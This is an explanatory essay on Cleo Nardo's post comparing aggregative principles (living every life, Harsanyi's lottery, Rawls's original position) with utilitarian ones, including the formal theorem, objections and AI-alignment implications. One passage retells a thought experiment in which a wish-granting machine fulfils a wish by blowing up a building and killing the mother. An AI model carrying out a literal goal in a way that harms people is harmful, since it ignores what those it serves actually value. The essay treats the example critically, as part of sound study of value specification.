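# Cleo Nardo's "Appraising aggregativism and utilitarianism"

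## What is aggregativism, and which thought experiments does it build on?

Aggregativism is a strategy in moral philosophy for making choices that affect a whole population. The *social planner* is whoever makes such a choice, whether a person, a government or a machine. An aggregativist planner combines everyone's lives into one imagined prospect and chooses as a self-interested human facing that prospect would. A utilitarian planner instead scores each possible state of society and picks the option with the highest score.

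Cleo Nardo's *Appraising aggregativism and utilitarianism*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 21 June 2024, compares the two strategies. Nardo counts seven advantages for aggregativism and two objections to it, and concludes that the advantages outweigh the objections, though Nardo considers the objections serious and in need of further work. The post opens with a remark by the economist Kenneth Arrow, who was willing to add things up across people but asked, "What are those objects we are adding up?" Nardo in effect answers that we should combine the lives themselves, without using numbers.

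The post is the last of six in Nardo's sequence *Game Theory without Argmax*, which develops a mathematical framework for modelling agents without utility functions or maximisation, with some applications to AI safety. In standard game theory, an agent assigns a number to each option and picks the one with the highest number. In the opening post, Nardo treats this as one of many rules for getting from a task to a set of acceptable options. An agent could instead accept any option that beats some default, or any option in the top few per cent.

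Two companion posts by Nardo apply the idea to ethics. *Aggregative Principles of Social Justice* puts three well-known thought experiments into a common mathematical form and shows how to generate similar ones. *Aggregative principles approximate utilitarian principles* proves that under certain conditions an aggregative principle and a matching utilitarian one permit exactly the same choices.

Aggregativism is a family of views that combine lives in different ways. In the version Nardo likes best, you imagine that you will live every human life in turn. A person could reject that version and still accept another way of combining lives.

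### Three ways to face everyone's life

In the thought experiment Live Every Life Once, or LELO, you live every life, one after another, in order of birth. The philosopher William MacAskill gives a version in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Your first life begins in Africa about 300,000 years ago. When it ends, you travel back in time to become the second human being, then the third, and so on through everyone who has lived and everyone still to come. MacAskill then asks what you would want people to do today if you knew that all those future lives were yours. For example, how much carbon dioxide should they emit, and how careful should they be with technologies that could cut the future short? You would have a selfish reason not to poison a river, because you would drink from it many lives later.

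Nardo suggests that the traveller loses all memory of each life before the next begins. Without a stipulation like this, the prospect would hardly be a human one, and nobody knows how a person who remembered ten thousand childhoods would choose.

The idea is older than its name. MacAskill credits Georgia Ray's essay "The Funnel of Human Experience" (2018) and notes a similar premise in Andy Weir's short story "The Egg" (2009), in which a man dies and learns that every human life is his. The philosopher Roger Crisp traces the idea further back, to C. I. Lewis. Nardo had not found the source in Lewis's work, but a commenter on Nardo's post identified it as *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946).

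The economist Loren Fryxell coined the name LELO in a 2024 paper, "XU", which Nardo believes to be the first formal treatment. In an earlier Oxford talk, *A Theory of Experienced Utility and Utilitarianism*, Fryxell (2019) treated each alternative as something a person experiences over time. Fryxell gave axioms under which the utility of an experience equals the intensity of the person's preference at each instant, integrated over the experience. A further ethical postulate extended the measure from individuals to society, and the resulting social preferences were utilitarian. Such a measure suits LELO well because the integral over two lives joined end to end is the sum of the integrals over each.

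John Harsanyi, also an economist, proposed a different exercise in papers of 1953 and 1955. In Harsanyi's Lottery (HL), the planner will live only one life, and a lottery decides whose. In a society of a million people, the planner has a one-in-a-million chance of being each of them. The mathematics would also work with unequal chances, but the planner would no longer be impartial. For example, suppose the planner has 100 units of some resource to share among three people, and its value to a person grows with the logarithm of the amount, so each extra unit matters less than the one before. With equal chances, the planner does best to split it evenly. If the planner instead has a one-half chance of being the first person and a quarter chance of being each of the others, the best split is 50, 25 and 25.

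A lottery and a sequence of lives are more similar than they seem. A commenter on the first companion post pointed to Frank Ramsey's "Truth and Probability" (1926), which explains degrees of belief through repetition. On his account, someone who believes a thing to degree two-thirds acts as they would if they had to repeat the act three times, with the belief true twice and false once. Ramsey added that the person might need to have no memory of the earlier rounds, the same amnesia Nardo builds into LELO. However, Ramsey was considering only one person's choices.

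The last thought experiment is John Rawls's original position, from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which Nardo abbreviates to ROI. The planner again does not know whose life they will live, but this time has no probabilities either, a condition that economists call Knightian uncertainty. There is no lottery, and for all the planner knows, a friend or an enemy is assigning the lives. Nardo suggests that such a planner would not torture one person even for a great benefit to everyone else, because the planner might turn out to be that person. In Rawls's own, richer version, the parties choose the basic principles of a society from behind a "veil of ignorance". Nardo keeps only the ignorance about who one will be.

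Of the three, only LELO's planner knows exactly what is coming, but what is coming is a lifetime of many millennia, which no human being has ever faced. Under HL and ROI, the planner ends up with an ordinary life that somebody in the society really leads.

### The two formulas

To state the view exactly, Nardo defines a *personal outcome* as a full description of how things go for one individual, and a *social outcome* as the same for society as a whole. The *social zeta function*, ζ, turns a social outcome into the single personal outcome that the planner is to imagine facing. LELO, HL and ROI each have their own ζ.

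The *human choice model*, Π, is also a function. It takes the available options, along with the personal outcome each would bring, and returns the set of options that a self-interested human might choose. If some options lead to finding a dollar and the rest to drowning in a swamp, Π presumably returns only the options that lead to the dollar. If a human might choose any of several options, Π returns all of them, without assigning probabilities.

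Similarly, the operation *argmax* takes a menu with a number attached to each option and returns the option or options with the highest number.

Now let f stand for the consequences of the options, so that f(x) is the social outcome that option x would bring. A principle of social choice, Ψ, takes f as its input and returns the options that the planner may choose. An aggregative principle has the form

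Ψ(f) = Π(ζ∘f)

and a utilitarian principle has the form

Ψ(f) = argmax(u∘f)

where u is a *social utility function*, which gives every social outcome a number. The small circle is an instruction to apply f first and then the function to its left.

In *Aggregative principles approximate utilitarian principles*, Nardo gives the example of a planner choosing a tax rate of 10, 20 or 30 per cent. The function f gives the revenue, inequality and unemployment that would follow from each rate. The utilitarian planner uses u to convert each result into a number and chooses the rate with the highest number. If u were gross world product, the planner would have to choose whichever rate made the world richest. The aggregativist planner converts each result into a prospect for one person, then uses Π to determine which of the three prospects a human might choose.

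Nardo uses "utilitarianism" more broadly than most philosophers do. A principle is utilitarian in this sense if its last step is taking the maximum. The function u can measure total happiness, average happiness, the welfare of the worst-off person, or something that includes equality and freedom.

Giving up that step lets Nardo's wider framework model choices that no single utility function can reproduce. A commenter on the opening post of the sequence doubted that it gained anything, because some utility function can reproduce most of the behaviour the framework allows. That is true of a single decision, as Nardo proves in a footnote: if u assigns 1 to the outcome of the chosen option and 0 to every other outcome, argmax will permit the choice. But a utilitarian has to use the same u for every decision. If two options lead to the same outcome and a human would take one and refuse the other,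 no u can match that human, because u depends only on outcomes.

### A society of three

Ada lives 80 years in comfort (a), Ben 60 years with a chronic illness (b), and Chloe 40 years in poverty (c). Ada is the eldest and Chloe the youngest. Each version of ζ turns these three lives into a different prospect.

- LELO: a ▹ b ▹ c. The planner faces 180 years, all of them certain: 80 of comfort, then 60 of illness, then 40 of poverty.
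- HL: ⟨a: 1/3 | b: 1/3 | c: 1/3⟩. The planner faces one of the three lives, with a one-third chance of each.
- ROI: a ⊕ b ⊕ c. The planner faces one of the three lives and has no odds to go on.

Suppose next that the planner can change Ben's life, and only Ben's, so that it matches either Ada's or Chloe's.

| Principle | Ben's life matches Ada's | Ben's life matches Chloe's |
|---|---|---|
| LELO | 160 years of comfort, then 40 of poverty | 80 years of comfort, then 80 of poverty |
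| HL | Two-thirds chance of comfort, one-third of poverty | One-third chance of comfort, two-thirds of poverty |
| ROI | Comfort or poverty, no odds | Comfort or poverty, no odds |

Under LELO or HL, almost any self-interested human would choose the comfortable life for Ben. Under ROI, the two prospects are identical, so self-interest gives the planner no reason to help him. Nardo points out the same oddity in larger societies, where ROI yields the same prospect for 100 wealthy people and one destitute person as for 100 destitute people and one wealthy one.

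Each ζ discards some information. ROI keeps only which kinds of life occur. HL also keeps their proportions, and LELO keeps the number of lives and their order. The order can affect the choice if people care whether the bad years come first or last.

The formal definitions assume that the same finite population exists whatever the planner does, and Nardo leaves relaxing this assumption to future work. This is a gap, because some of the most interesting uses of LELO concern how many people there should be.

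### Other members of the family

In the first companion post, Nardo generalizes the three constructions into one recipe. It starts with the population as a collection, replaces each person with the life that person leads, and then reduces the collection of lives to a single life. The collection is a list for LELO, which has an order; a probability distribution for HL, which has weights; and a set for ROI, which has neither. Mathematicians call a kind of collection a *monad* and a way of reducing such collections to one item an *algebra*. The reduction must follow two rules. A collection that holds only one life must reduce to that life, and grouping must not change the result, so joining the lives within each century and then joining the centuries must give the same life as joining them all at once. A commenter objected that some monads are nothing like collections, and Nardo agreed that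 equating the two was "a bit strong", but the recipe does not depend on equating them.

The recipe also allows new principles, including one that averages lives inside a language model. Nardo asks what lies halfway between two lives. One person is happily married with two children and a dull career, while another is single and childless and loves their job. HL offers an even chance of each life, but a planner might want a single life that is partly like both. So Nardo proposes writing a description of each person's life, running it through a model such as GPT-3, and recording the model's internal activations, which are a long list of numbers computed from the text. The planner averages these numbers across the population, searches for a description whose activations are close to the average, and chooses as if about to live the life it describes.

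The method reduces to classical utilitarianism if the string contains only one number per life, its utility, while it becomes HL again if the string has a separate number for the probability of every possible life history. Nardo hopes that a string of intermediate length would capture what people care about and still be short enough to handle. However, finding a matching description is a hard problem, and nothing guarantees that better individual lives will produce a better average life. Nardo thinks any aggregative principle worth following must guarantee this improvement.

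Belonging to the family therefore doesn't by itself count in a principle's favor. Nardo also considers a principle on which the planner lives every life simultaneously, as a person might play tennis and listen to Bach at the same time. It has the right mathematical form, at least if no two facts about people's lives conflict, but Nardo rejects it because the prospect is so alien that a human's preferences about it would be a poor guide to morality.

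## When do aggregativism and utilitarianism recommend the same choice?

Nardo's proof that an aggregative principle and a matching utilitarian one permit the same choices rests on three conditions.

### The theorem

Let p₁, …, pₙ be the lives that the n members of a society lead in the social outcome s. Let α be the method that ζ uses to combine them, so that ζ(s) = α(p₁, …, pₙ). Let β be a method of combining numbers, such as adding them up. The three conditions are:

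1. Humans maximise a personal utility function v, which gives every personal outcome a number. In symbols, Π(g) = argmax(v∘g), where g(x) is the personal outcome that option x would bring.
2. The utility of the combined lives equals the combination of their utilities: v(α(p₁, …, pₙ)) = β(v(p₁), …, v(pₙ)).
3. Social utility combines personal utilities in the same way: u(s) = β(v(p₁), …, v(pₙ)).

The first two claims are about human psychology, and the third is about ethics because it defines what makes one society better than another.

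The proof takes only a few steps. By the definition of ζ, v(ζ(s)) is v(α(p₁, …, pₙ)). The second condition turns this into β(v(p₁), …, v(pₙ)), which is u(s) by the third. So u = v∘ζ. The first condition then gives

Ψ(f) = Π(ζ∘f) = argmax(v∘ζ∘f) = argmax(u∘f)

and the last expression is the utilitarian principle.

Each of the three thought experiments has its own α, and each α has a natural partner β.

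| Principle | How lives combine (α) | How utilities combine (β) | Matching utilitarian principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| LELO | One after another | Sum | Total utilitarianism |
| HL | A lottery with equal chances | Mean | Average utilitarianism |
| ROI | One of them, with no odds | Minimum | Rawls's difference principle |

The sum for LELO includes people not yet born, so Nardo calls the matching view "longtermist" total utilitarianism. Nardo uses a simplified version of the difference principle that ranks societies by the utility of their worst-off member. Rawls himself applied the principle to a society's basic institutions and measured people's shares of goods such as income and wealth.

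Nardo thinks these pairings explain why MacAskill, Harsanyi and Rawls each used a thought experiment of this kind to argue for the principle beside it in the table. Anyone who accepts both the thought experiment and the matching account of how people value combined lives ends up with the matching principle.

### An example

Suppose policy A gives three people, in birth order, lives worth 10, 10 and 10, while policy B gives them 1, 10 and 25.

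| Method | Policy A | Policy B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 30 | 36 | B |
| Mean | 10 | 12 | B |
| Minimum | 10 | 1 | A |
| Sum, halving each successive life | 17.5 | 12.25 | A |

If the conditions hold, a planner who follows LELO or HL chooses B, and one who follows ROI chooses A. The sum and the mean give the same ranking whenever the population is fixed, because the mean is the sum divided by the number of people.

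The last row drops the second condition. If the human cares half as much about each life as about the one before it, policy A is worth 10 + 5 + 2.5 = 17.5 and policy B is worth 1 + 5 + 6.25 = 12.25. So LELO now recommends A, while total utilitarianism still recommends B. Any discount of more than about 23 per cent per life reverses LELO's recommendation.

### Where the second condition fails

For LELO, the second condition requires the value of a sequence of lives to be exactly the sum of the values of the individual lives. Nardo thinks this is roughly true of people but lists three ways it fails.

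People care about the order of their experiences. They would rather learn than unlearn, and would rather have a life that improves than one that declines, even if both contain the same moments and so have the same sum. People also discount the future, so a good week counts for less if it comes later. And the value of an experience depends on what came before it. Someone who has just read *Moby Dick* or *Oliver Twist* would usually rather read the other next than reread the same book. But after ten years of marriage, many people would prefer another ten with the same person to ten with somebody new.

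Under LELO, a taste for consistency or variety within one life becomes a view about society. Commenting on the post *Population ethics and the value of variety*, Nardo points out that if a person values keeping one religion throughout life, LELO implies it is better for Alice and Bob to share a religion than to have different ones. A taste for variety would likewise favour diversity. Under total and average utilitarianism, such patterns have no value of their own. However, these tastes may not carry over to LELO, because Nardo builds amnesia into it. A traveller who forgets each life can enjoy *Moby Dick* for the first time in every life, so the taste for novelty carries over only if people want variety for its own sake, even when they don't notice it.

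For HL, the second condition requires that a lottery be worth the average of its prizes, weighted by their chances. Nardo again gives exceptions. You might be equally content to die on Monday or on Tuesday and still hate not knowing which. You might like letting chance decide which of two people you marry. More seriously, you might treat even a tiny risk of catastrophe as much worse than no risk. If a decent life is worth 100 and a catastrophe is worth minus a million, then by the averaging rule a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe makes your prospect worse by about a thousandth of a point. Someone who would give up much more than that to eliminate the risk doesn't follow the rule.

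Nardo accepts the condition for lotteries anyway, and thinks it fits them far better than it fits sequences of lives. Nardo's reason is that mainstream economics assumes expected utility theory, which implies the averaging rule, but also assumes time discounting, which contradicts the adding rule.

Expected utility theory rests on four axioms from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. A person must be able to compare any two prospects (completeness), must not prefer things in a circle (transitivity), and must not value anything infinitely more than something else (continuity). If they prefer one prospect to another, they must still prefer it after the same third prospect is mixed into both in the same proportion (independence). Anyone who satisfies all four axioms chooses as if maximising the average value of some utility function.

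Economists assume the axioms, but that is only weak evidence that people obey them. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020) note in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* that experiments have documented violations of completeness and independence, and that continuity is difficult to test. In a typical violation of independence, someone prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. Independence rules out this switch, because the second pair of options is the first pair with a three-in-four chance of getting nothing mixed into each.

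For ROI, the condition requires extreme pessimism. A prospect without probabilities must be worth no more than its worst possible outcome. A prospect that might be torture or might be a comfortable life would then be exactly as bad as certain torture, and almost nobody would regard those as equal. Nardo still finds the rule reasonable, because a planner without probabilities has little else to base a choice on, and because the statistician Abraham Wald's well-known "maximin" rule works the same way.

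Taking the midpoint between the best and worst possibilities instead would break the requirement that grouping make no difference. For example, three possible lives worth 0, 4 and 10 have a midpoint of 5 when considered together. But if you group the first two, their midpoint is 2, and the midpoint of 2 and 10 is 6. Nardo concedes that the three conditions together are probably least plausible for ROI.

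### How much the theorem proves

The first condition, that humans maximise v, is enough to make the aggregative principle utilitarian in Nardo's broad sense. The principle is then argmax(v∘ζ∘f), and the function u = v∘ζ gives every social outcome a number. The other two conditions only determine which utilitarian principle it is. The planner in the example, who halved the weight of each successive life, was still maximising a sum, with weights of 1, ½ and ¼.

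So most of the failures in the previous section separate aggregativism from total utilitarianism, average utilitarianism or the difference principle, but not from utilitarianism as Nardo defines it. Aggregativism differs from every form of utilitarianism only if human choices are ones that no v could reproduce. Someone with circular preferences would make such choices, as would someone who would accept a car as a gift but never steal it, even if both options led to the same personal outcome.

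Nardo claims only that aggregativism approximates utilitarianism to the degree that the conditions hold, not that they hold exactly. The theorem covers only the exact case, but a rough bound is easy to add. Suppose that humans maximise v, and that v(ζ(s)) and u(s) never differ by more than ε. Then the aggregativist's choice has a social utility within 2ε of the best available, because v(ζ(s)) can overstate the social utility of the chosen option by at most ε and understate that of the best option by at most ε. The two planners might still choose different options, but if ε is small, the utilitarian would not think the difference mattered much.

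*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that small violations of the main assumption in a related theorem by Harsanyi produce only small departures from a utilitarian sum.

There is good reason to doubt that ε is small for LELO. A discount of 1 per cent per life makes little difference among three people, but it means that any number of equally good lives can never be worth more than 100 times the first. The second condition can therefore fail badly for a whole population even if it nearly holds for one human lifetime.

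### Does rationality leave anything to compare?

In a comment on Nardo's final post, Gustav Alexandrie doubted that it made sense to contrast HL and LELO with utilitarianism. Harsanyi's 1953 paper had shown that a planner in HL who obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms will maximise average expected utility. Fryxell had shown something similar for LELO, given suitable axioms about preferences over time. If the imagined human is rational, then the two thought experiments are arguments for utilitarianism rather than alternatives to it.

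Nardo first replied that the axioms describe real people only approximately, and that how closely they do so is an empirical question. Alexandrie answered that morality concerns the preferences we *should* have, rather than the ones we do have, and that "morality presumably does not require irrationality". On this argument, the preferences we should have satisfy the axioms because rational preferences do.

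Nardo wants a moral theory to take its features from human beings. It should be exactly as risk-averse as self-interested people are, and should match them in how heavily it discounts the future, how much it favours inaction and how far it judges options only by their consequences. Aggregativism makes all these adjustments to utilitarianism at once. When Alexandrie pointed out that utilitarians could add time discounting to their own theory, Nardo agreed, but suspected they would be doing so because people discount the future.

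Nardo also replies that utilitarians need a personal utility function before they can add or average anything, and that it is unclear where they would find one if people are as irrational as Nardo believes. They could first idealise human preferences to remove the mistakes, but aggregativists could idealise Π in the same way.

Alexandrie thought it plausible that, if there are objective moral truths, any correct moral view must satisfy the axioms. Alexandrie was less sure of this if there are none, but thought it would then be hard to justify any moral view.

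Alexandrie's argument is much stronger for HL than for the other two principles. The four axioms concern lotteries with known chances, such as HL. They don't apply to ROI, which has no known chances. For LELO, they ensure that the planner maximises something, but a person can satisfy all four and still discount later lives or care about their order. To get from LELO to total utilitarianism, Alexandrie needs Fryxell's further axioms, and Nardo considers the one that makes order irrelevant unrealistically strong.

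Even for HL, it is unclear what the planner is averaging. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the utility we infer from people's choices among lotteries may not be the welfare that classical utilitarians want to add up. Suppose you are indifferent between 40 good years for certain and a coin toss between 100 good years and immediate death. Judged by your attitude to lotteries, 40 years are worth half as much as 100, but if every year is equally good and we add them up, they are worth two-fifths as much. The planners in HL and LELO could therefore both be utilitarian and still use different numbers.

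### Arguments that need less than full rationality

Harsanyi's 1955 theorem does without the veil of ignorance. It assumes that each individual and the planner obey the axioms, and adds the Pareto principle, on which an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody is better overall. The planner's utility function must then have the form

w(x) = a₁u₁(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b

where uᵢ is the utility function of person i and the aᵢ are fixed weights. If the planner is also impartial and can compare one person's utility with another's, the weights are equal.

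*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) notes that two long debates followed, one about what the theorem means for ethics and the other about fairness in distribution. To illustrate the second, suppose a single dose of medicine can save either of two people. The expected sum of utilities is the same whether the planner tosses a coin or gives the dose to the first person, though tossing the coin seems fairer. HL doesn't distinguish the two options either, because the planner faces an even chance of dying in both cases.

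Later work has relaxed Harsanyi's assumptions. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) derives total utilitarianism, for populations of any size, without assuming that individuals or society obey expected utility theory. It relies on two dominance principles, one applied across possible states of the world and the other across individuals. This helps Alexandrie, since someone who rejects the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms may still find dominance hard to deny.

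McCarthy and colleagues, whose paper a commenter raised, start with any ranking of prospects for an individual, however it treats risk. They show that a few axioms about impartiality and Pareto then determine exactly one ranking for society. For a fixed population, the individual ranking need not satisfy completeness, continuity or independence. When the population can vary, they add only a mild condition about the possibility of not existing. The commenter complained that the approach still assumes something like a weaker form of independence, which is hard to justify separately. If so, the assumption is probably in the axioms that connect individuals to society, since the fixed-population theorem doesn't restrict the individual ranking.

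This result is useful to Nardo because it implies that HL with a realistically risk-averse human is a coherent principle. McCarthy and colleagues regard their theorems as vindicating a version of the veil of ignorance, and the theorems allow the person behind it to have attitudes to risk that expected utility theory forbids. Some of those attitudes lead to social rankings that economists usually call egalitarian. McCarthy and colleagues call such views "quasi utilitarian" and recommend reserving "utilitarian" for those that satisfy independence.

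But the paper also shows that, within its framework, independence for individuals is essentially equivalent to a strong form of the Pareto principle for society, so a planner who abandons independence gives up that principle too. Suppose four people all have the preferences about $3,000 and $4,000 described earlier. The planner can give the first person either $3,000 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, and the other three get nothing either way. Under HL, these options become a 25 per cent chance of $3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of $4,000, so the planner chooses the second, even though the first person would rather have the certain $3,000 and nobody else gains from the gamble.

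A second commenter on Nardo's final post argued more broadly that, behind the veil, the utilitarian choice maximises everyone's expected welfare, not only the planner's, so everyone is worse off in expectation whenever aggregativism recommends a different choice. In the earlier example, each person behind the veil expects 12 from policy B and only 10 from policy A. This argument is powerful if the numbers already reflect how people feel about risk. If they measure welfare in some other way, a person might reasonably accept a lower average to avoid the one-in-three chance of a life worth 1. And once the veil lifts, the first person is certain to get that life under B and has no reason to be glad of the higher average.

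The case of the four people is harder to answer because we can see, without appealing to a veil of ignorance, that somebody loses and nobody gains. In an exchange about a different example, Nardo accepted that aggregativism can violate the Pareto principle, but expected human psychology to limit how severe the violations would be.

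## Is a model of human choice a safer guide than maximising a utility function?

Nardo's first reason for preferring aggregativism is that it is less likely to "go off the rails". A utilitarian planner makes its final choice using argmax, which can select any option at all if it has the highest utility, whereas an aggregativist planner uses Π, a model of human choice that selects only what a human might do.

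### Two guarantees

Call any assignment of personal outcomes to options a *personal context*. Nardo shows that every aggregative principle comes with two guarantees:

- If a human would not choose an option in any personal context, the planner may never choose it.
- If a human might choose an option in every personal context, the planner may always choose it.

The guarantees follow because ζ∘f gives each option a personal outcome, whatever the social consequences f may be, and so is itself a personal context. The set of options the planner may choose, Π(ζ∘f), therefore excludes any option that Π excludes in every personal context, and includes any option that Π always includes. This reasoning doesn't depend on ζ, so the guarantees hold even if the planner combines lives foolishly.

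Utilitarianism offers neither guarantee. Let u be any social utility function that ranks some outcome s₊ above another, s₋, and let A be any non-empty set of options. If f maps every option in A to s₊ and every other option to s₋, then argmax(u∘f) = A. If A contains only "torture an innocent person", the planner has to torture. If A contains everything except "save the child from the burning building", the planner has to leave the child there.

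This construction assumes that any option could lead to any outcome. But a social outcome is a full description of a society, including whether the planner has tortured someone, so torture cannot lead to an outcome in which nobody was tortured. A utilitarian can assign very low utility to every outcome that includes torture, and would then choose torture only if the alternatives were even worse. This is weaker than a ban, but far stricter than permitting everything.

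A utilitarian can also rule out options before maximising. Nardo's opening post describes one way, which is to give the banned options a payoff so bad that a maximiser takes them only when nothing else is available. But somebody has to write the list of banned options, whereas Π already includes one.

The list of acts that Π rules out may be short. It certainly includes impossible acts, but those need no ban. Nardo also has in mind acts that violate moral constraints and acts that the philosopher Bernard Williams called "unthinkable", which a person would not even consider. But an act comes off the list if even one personal stake is large enough to make someone choose it. Someone who would never torture for money might do it to save their own child, in which case the first guarantee would not protect anyone from torture.

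People sometimes do terrible things when they have little at stake. In Stanley Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), 26 of 40 men paid $4.50 to take part gave a stranger what they believed were 450-volt shocks because an experimenter told them to continue. Π, the model of human choice, returns anything a human *might* do, so an accurate Π would leave many terrible options available.

Nardo uses the second guarantee to answer the complaint that utilitarianism demands too much, such as giving away your income. If a human might always do nothing, the planner may always do nothing. But almost nobody would do nothing if it meant drowning in a swamp, so the guarantee rarely applies to inaction. If it did apply, perhaps because people sometimes freeze in terror, it would allow the planner to do nothing while a billion people died.

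### The man on the footbridge

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless the planner diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Under HL, the planner has an equal chance of being any of the six. Diverting the trolley gives the planner a one-in-six chance of death, and doing nothing gives a five-in-six chance, so a self-interested human would divert it, as a utilitarian would.

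In the footbridge version, the planner can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man in front of it. Nardo thinks aggregativism would probably reject pushing him, because most humans would not commit murder even to improve their own odds of survival. But the chance of dying is the same as before, one in six if the planner pushes and five in six otherwise, so a human who cared only about what happened to them would treat the two cases alike and push the man.

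Nardo's verdict therefore needs a human who is self-interested about outcomes but has scruples about means. Many people are like that, and Nardo counts it as an advantage that the planner can adopt their scruples without anyone having to spell them out. But as *Aggregative principles approximate utilitarian principles* acknowledges, a human who maximises personal utility would not have such scruples. So Nardo cannot rely on both the footbridge verdict and the exact match with utilitarianism. The theory also no longer explains why pushing the man is wrong, since its verdict is only a judgement that people already make.

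It isn't even clear that people would refrain. In 1884, after nearly three weeks adrift in a lifeboat, the English sailors Tom Dudley and Edwin Stephens killed and ate their cabin boy. If some humans would push and others would not, Π returns both options and the planner may do either.

### Finding a 1000-bit proof

Nardo also argues that utilitarianism can require more computing power than any planner has. Suppose the planner must submit a string of 1000 bits. A valid proof of some mathematical statement θ leads to a great outcome, a string of all zeros to an okay one, and any other string to a bad one. Checking a string is easy, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) possible strings.

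Utilitarianism requires the planner to submit a proof of θ if one of that length exists, and the zeros otherwise. A planner who can't tell whether one exists can't knowingly follow the principle. Anyone can follow aggregativism here, because it requires the planner to do what a self-interested human in this position would do, which is submit the zeros to be safe.

Nardo makes a similar point about physical skill. Most people can't reliably jump 45 centimetres rather than 46, so neither Π nor an aggregative principle ever accepts one height without the other. A utilitarian principle, however, could require a jump of exactly 45 centimetres.

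Nardo's example of θ is Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It is still open, and Karazoupis (2026) treated it as a conjecture on 4 December in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. But 1000 bits is about 125 typed characters. When the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's AI system Claude in November 2026, the proof took about 17 million lines of code, according to Yates (2026) in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would almost certainly be too long to fit, in which case the utilitarian planner should also submit zeros. The argument works better for a statement with a short proof that nobody has found.

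To show that the search is hard, Nardo notes that finding proofs of limited length is an NP-complete problem. Solutions to NP problems are quick to check, and a fast method for solving any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nardo adds in a footnote that the time needed to solve NP-complete problems grows exponentially with their size.

That last claim needs updating. 3-SAT is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a logical formula. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time required to solve it grows at least as fast as 2ᶜⁿ for some constant c above zero. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm whose exponent grows like n log log n / √(log n), which is slower than n, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time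 Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes it.

This hardly helps Nardo's planner. Fortnow points out that OpenAI's algorithm gives nothing new for some other NP problems, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is still an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that could fit in a computer's memory. It also remains unknown whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

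The practical situation has changed more, because AI models can now find some proofs themselves. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine this happening within five years. Nardo's planner submits zeros because a human has little chance of finding the proof. A machine planner might have a good chance, but if it copied an unaided human, it would submit zeros even after finding the proof. Nardo could give the imagined human the same software, but Π would then change with every new tool.

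The example also does not fit the formalism well, because Π depends only on the function from options to outcomes, not on how that function is described. Suppose θ has exactly one 1000-bit proof. Then "a proof of θ leads to the great outcome" and "this particular string leads to the great outcome" describe the same function. A human who heard the second description would type in the string at once, but Π has to give the same answer in both cases. If it accepts both the proof and the zeros, the planner may submit zeros even when someone has just handed over the proof.

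The standard utilitarian reply to the whole argument is that the principle defines what makes a choice right and was never meant as a procedure for making choices. Nardo credits the distinction to a 1971 paper by R. E. Bales and calls the reply fair, but still thinks aggregativism's ability to guide action here counts in its favour. This would be a small advantage at most, because a utilitarian who can't find the proof can still compare the available strategies, and submitting zeros is better than guessing.

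### Writing down what people value

Nardo thinks the most glaring problem with utilitarianism is how much information it would take to define the utility function u. The definition would have to rank every possible society in the language of physics, without words like "friendship" or "justice". It would have to cover everything that matters, how much it matters, and how to deal with risk and the distant future. Argmax is too simple to supply any of this detail, so u must contain all of it. Nardo concludes that designing a superintelligent AI by specifying a suitable utility function is infeasible.

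Nardo refers here to essays by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, including "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes". In that essay, someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far away from it. The wish leaves out nearly everything the person cares about, and a wish-granting machine fulfils it by blowing up the building and hurling the mother's body out.

The aggregativist's instruction "join all the lives end to end" is short, but Π already contains a huge amount of information about what people want, so the two together might be detailed enough. However, somebody still has to specify Π, which is the second of Nardo's two objections to aggregativism. A utilitarian could use the same information. If human choices reveal even a rough personal utility function v, then "add up v over everyone" defines u just as briefly.

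Nardo gives three reasons why a model of human choice (Π) is easier to specify than a utility function (u). What a human might choose is a question of fact, whereas u requires value judgements. Researchers can study human choices through experiments and brain imaging, or train a neural network to predict them. Planners can also ask themselves what they would do, though Nardo concedes that people often predict their own behaviour badly. The first reason seems overstated, because people differ in their attitudes to risk and delay, and deciding whose choices Π should model is a value judgement.

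### Learning from ten million choices

A year after Nardo's post, Marcel Binz and colleagues tried something close to the neural-network proposal. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025), they created a model called Centaur by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on written records of 160 psychology experiments. In these experiments, more than 60,000 people made over ten million choices in tasks such as gambling, memorising items and learning which slot machine paid best.

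The researchers tested Centaur on participants whose choices they had kept out of the training data. Its average score was equivalent to giving a probability of about 64 per cent to the participant's actual choice. The figure was about 57 per cent for the specialised models psychologists had built for particular tasks, and 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training. Centaur also predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a familiar task or added a third slot machine to a task that had used two.

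Critics doubt that Centaur chooses the way people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a short-term memory test, while people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for several tasks with an order to give the same answer every time. On some of the tasks, Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the specialised models did. This suggests that it relied partly on statistical patterns in the answers rather than on the instructions.

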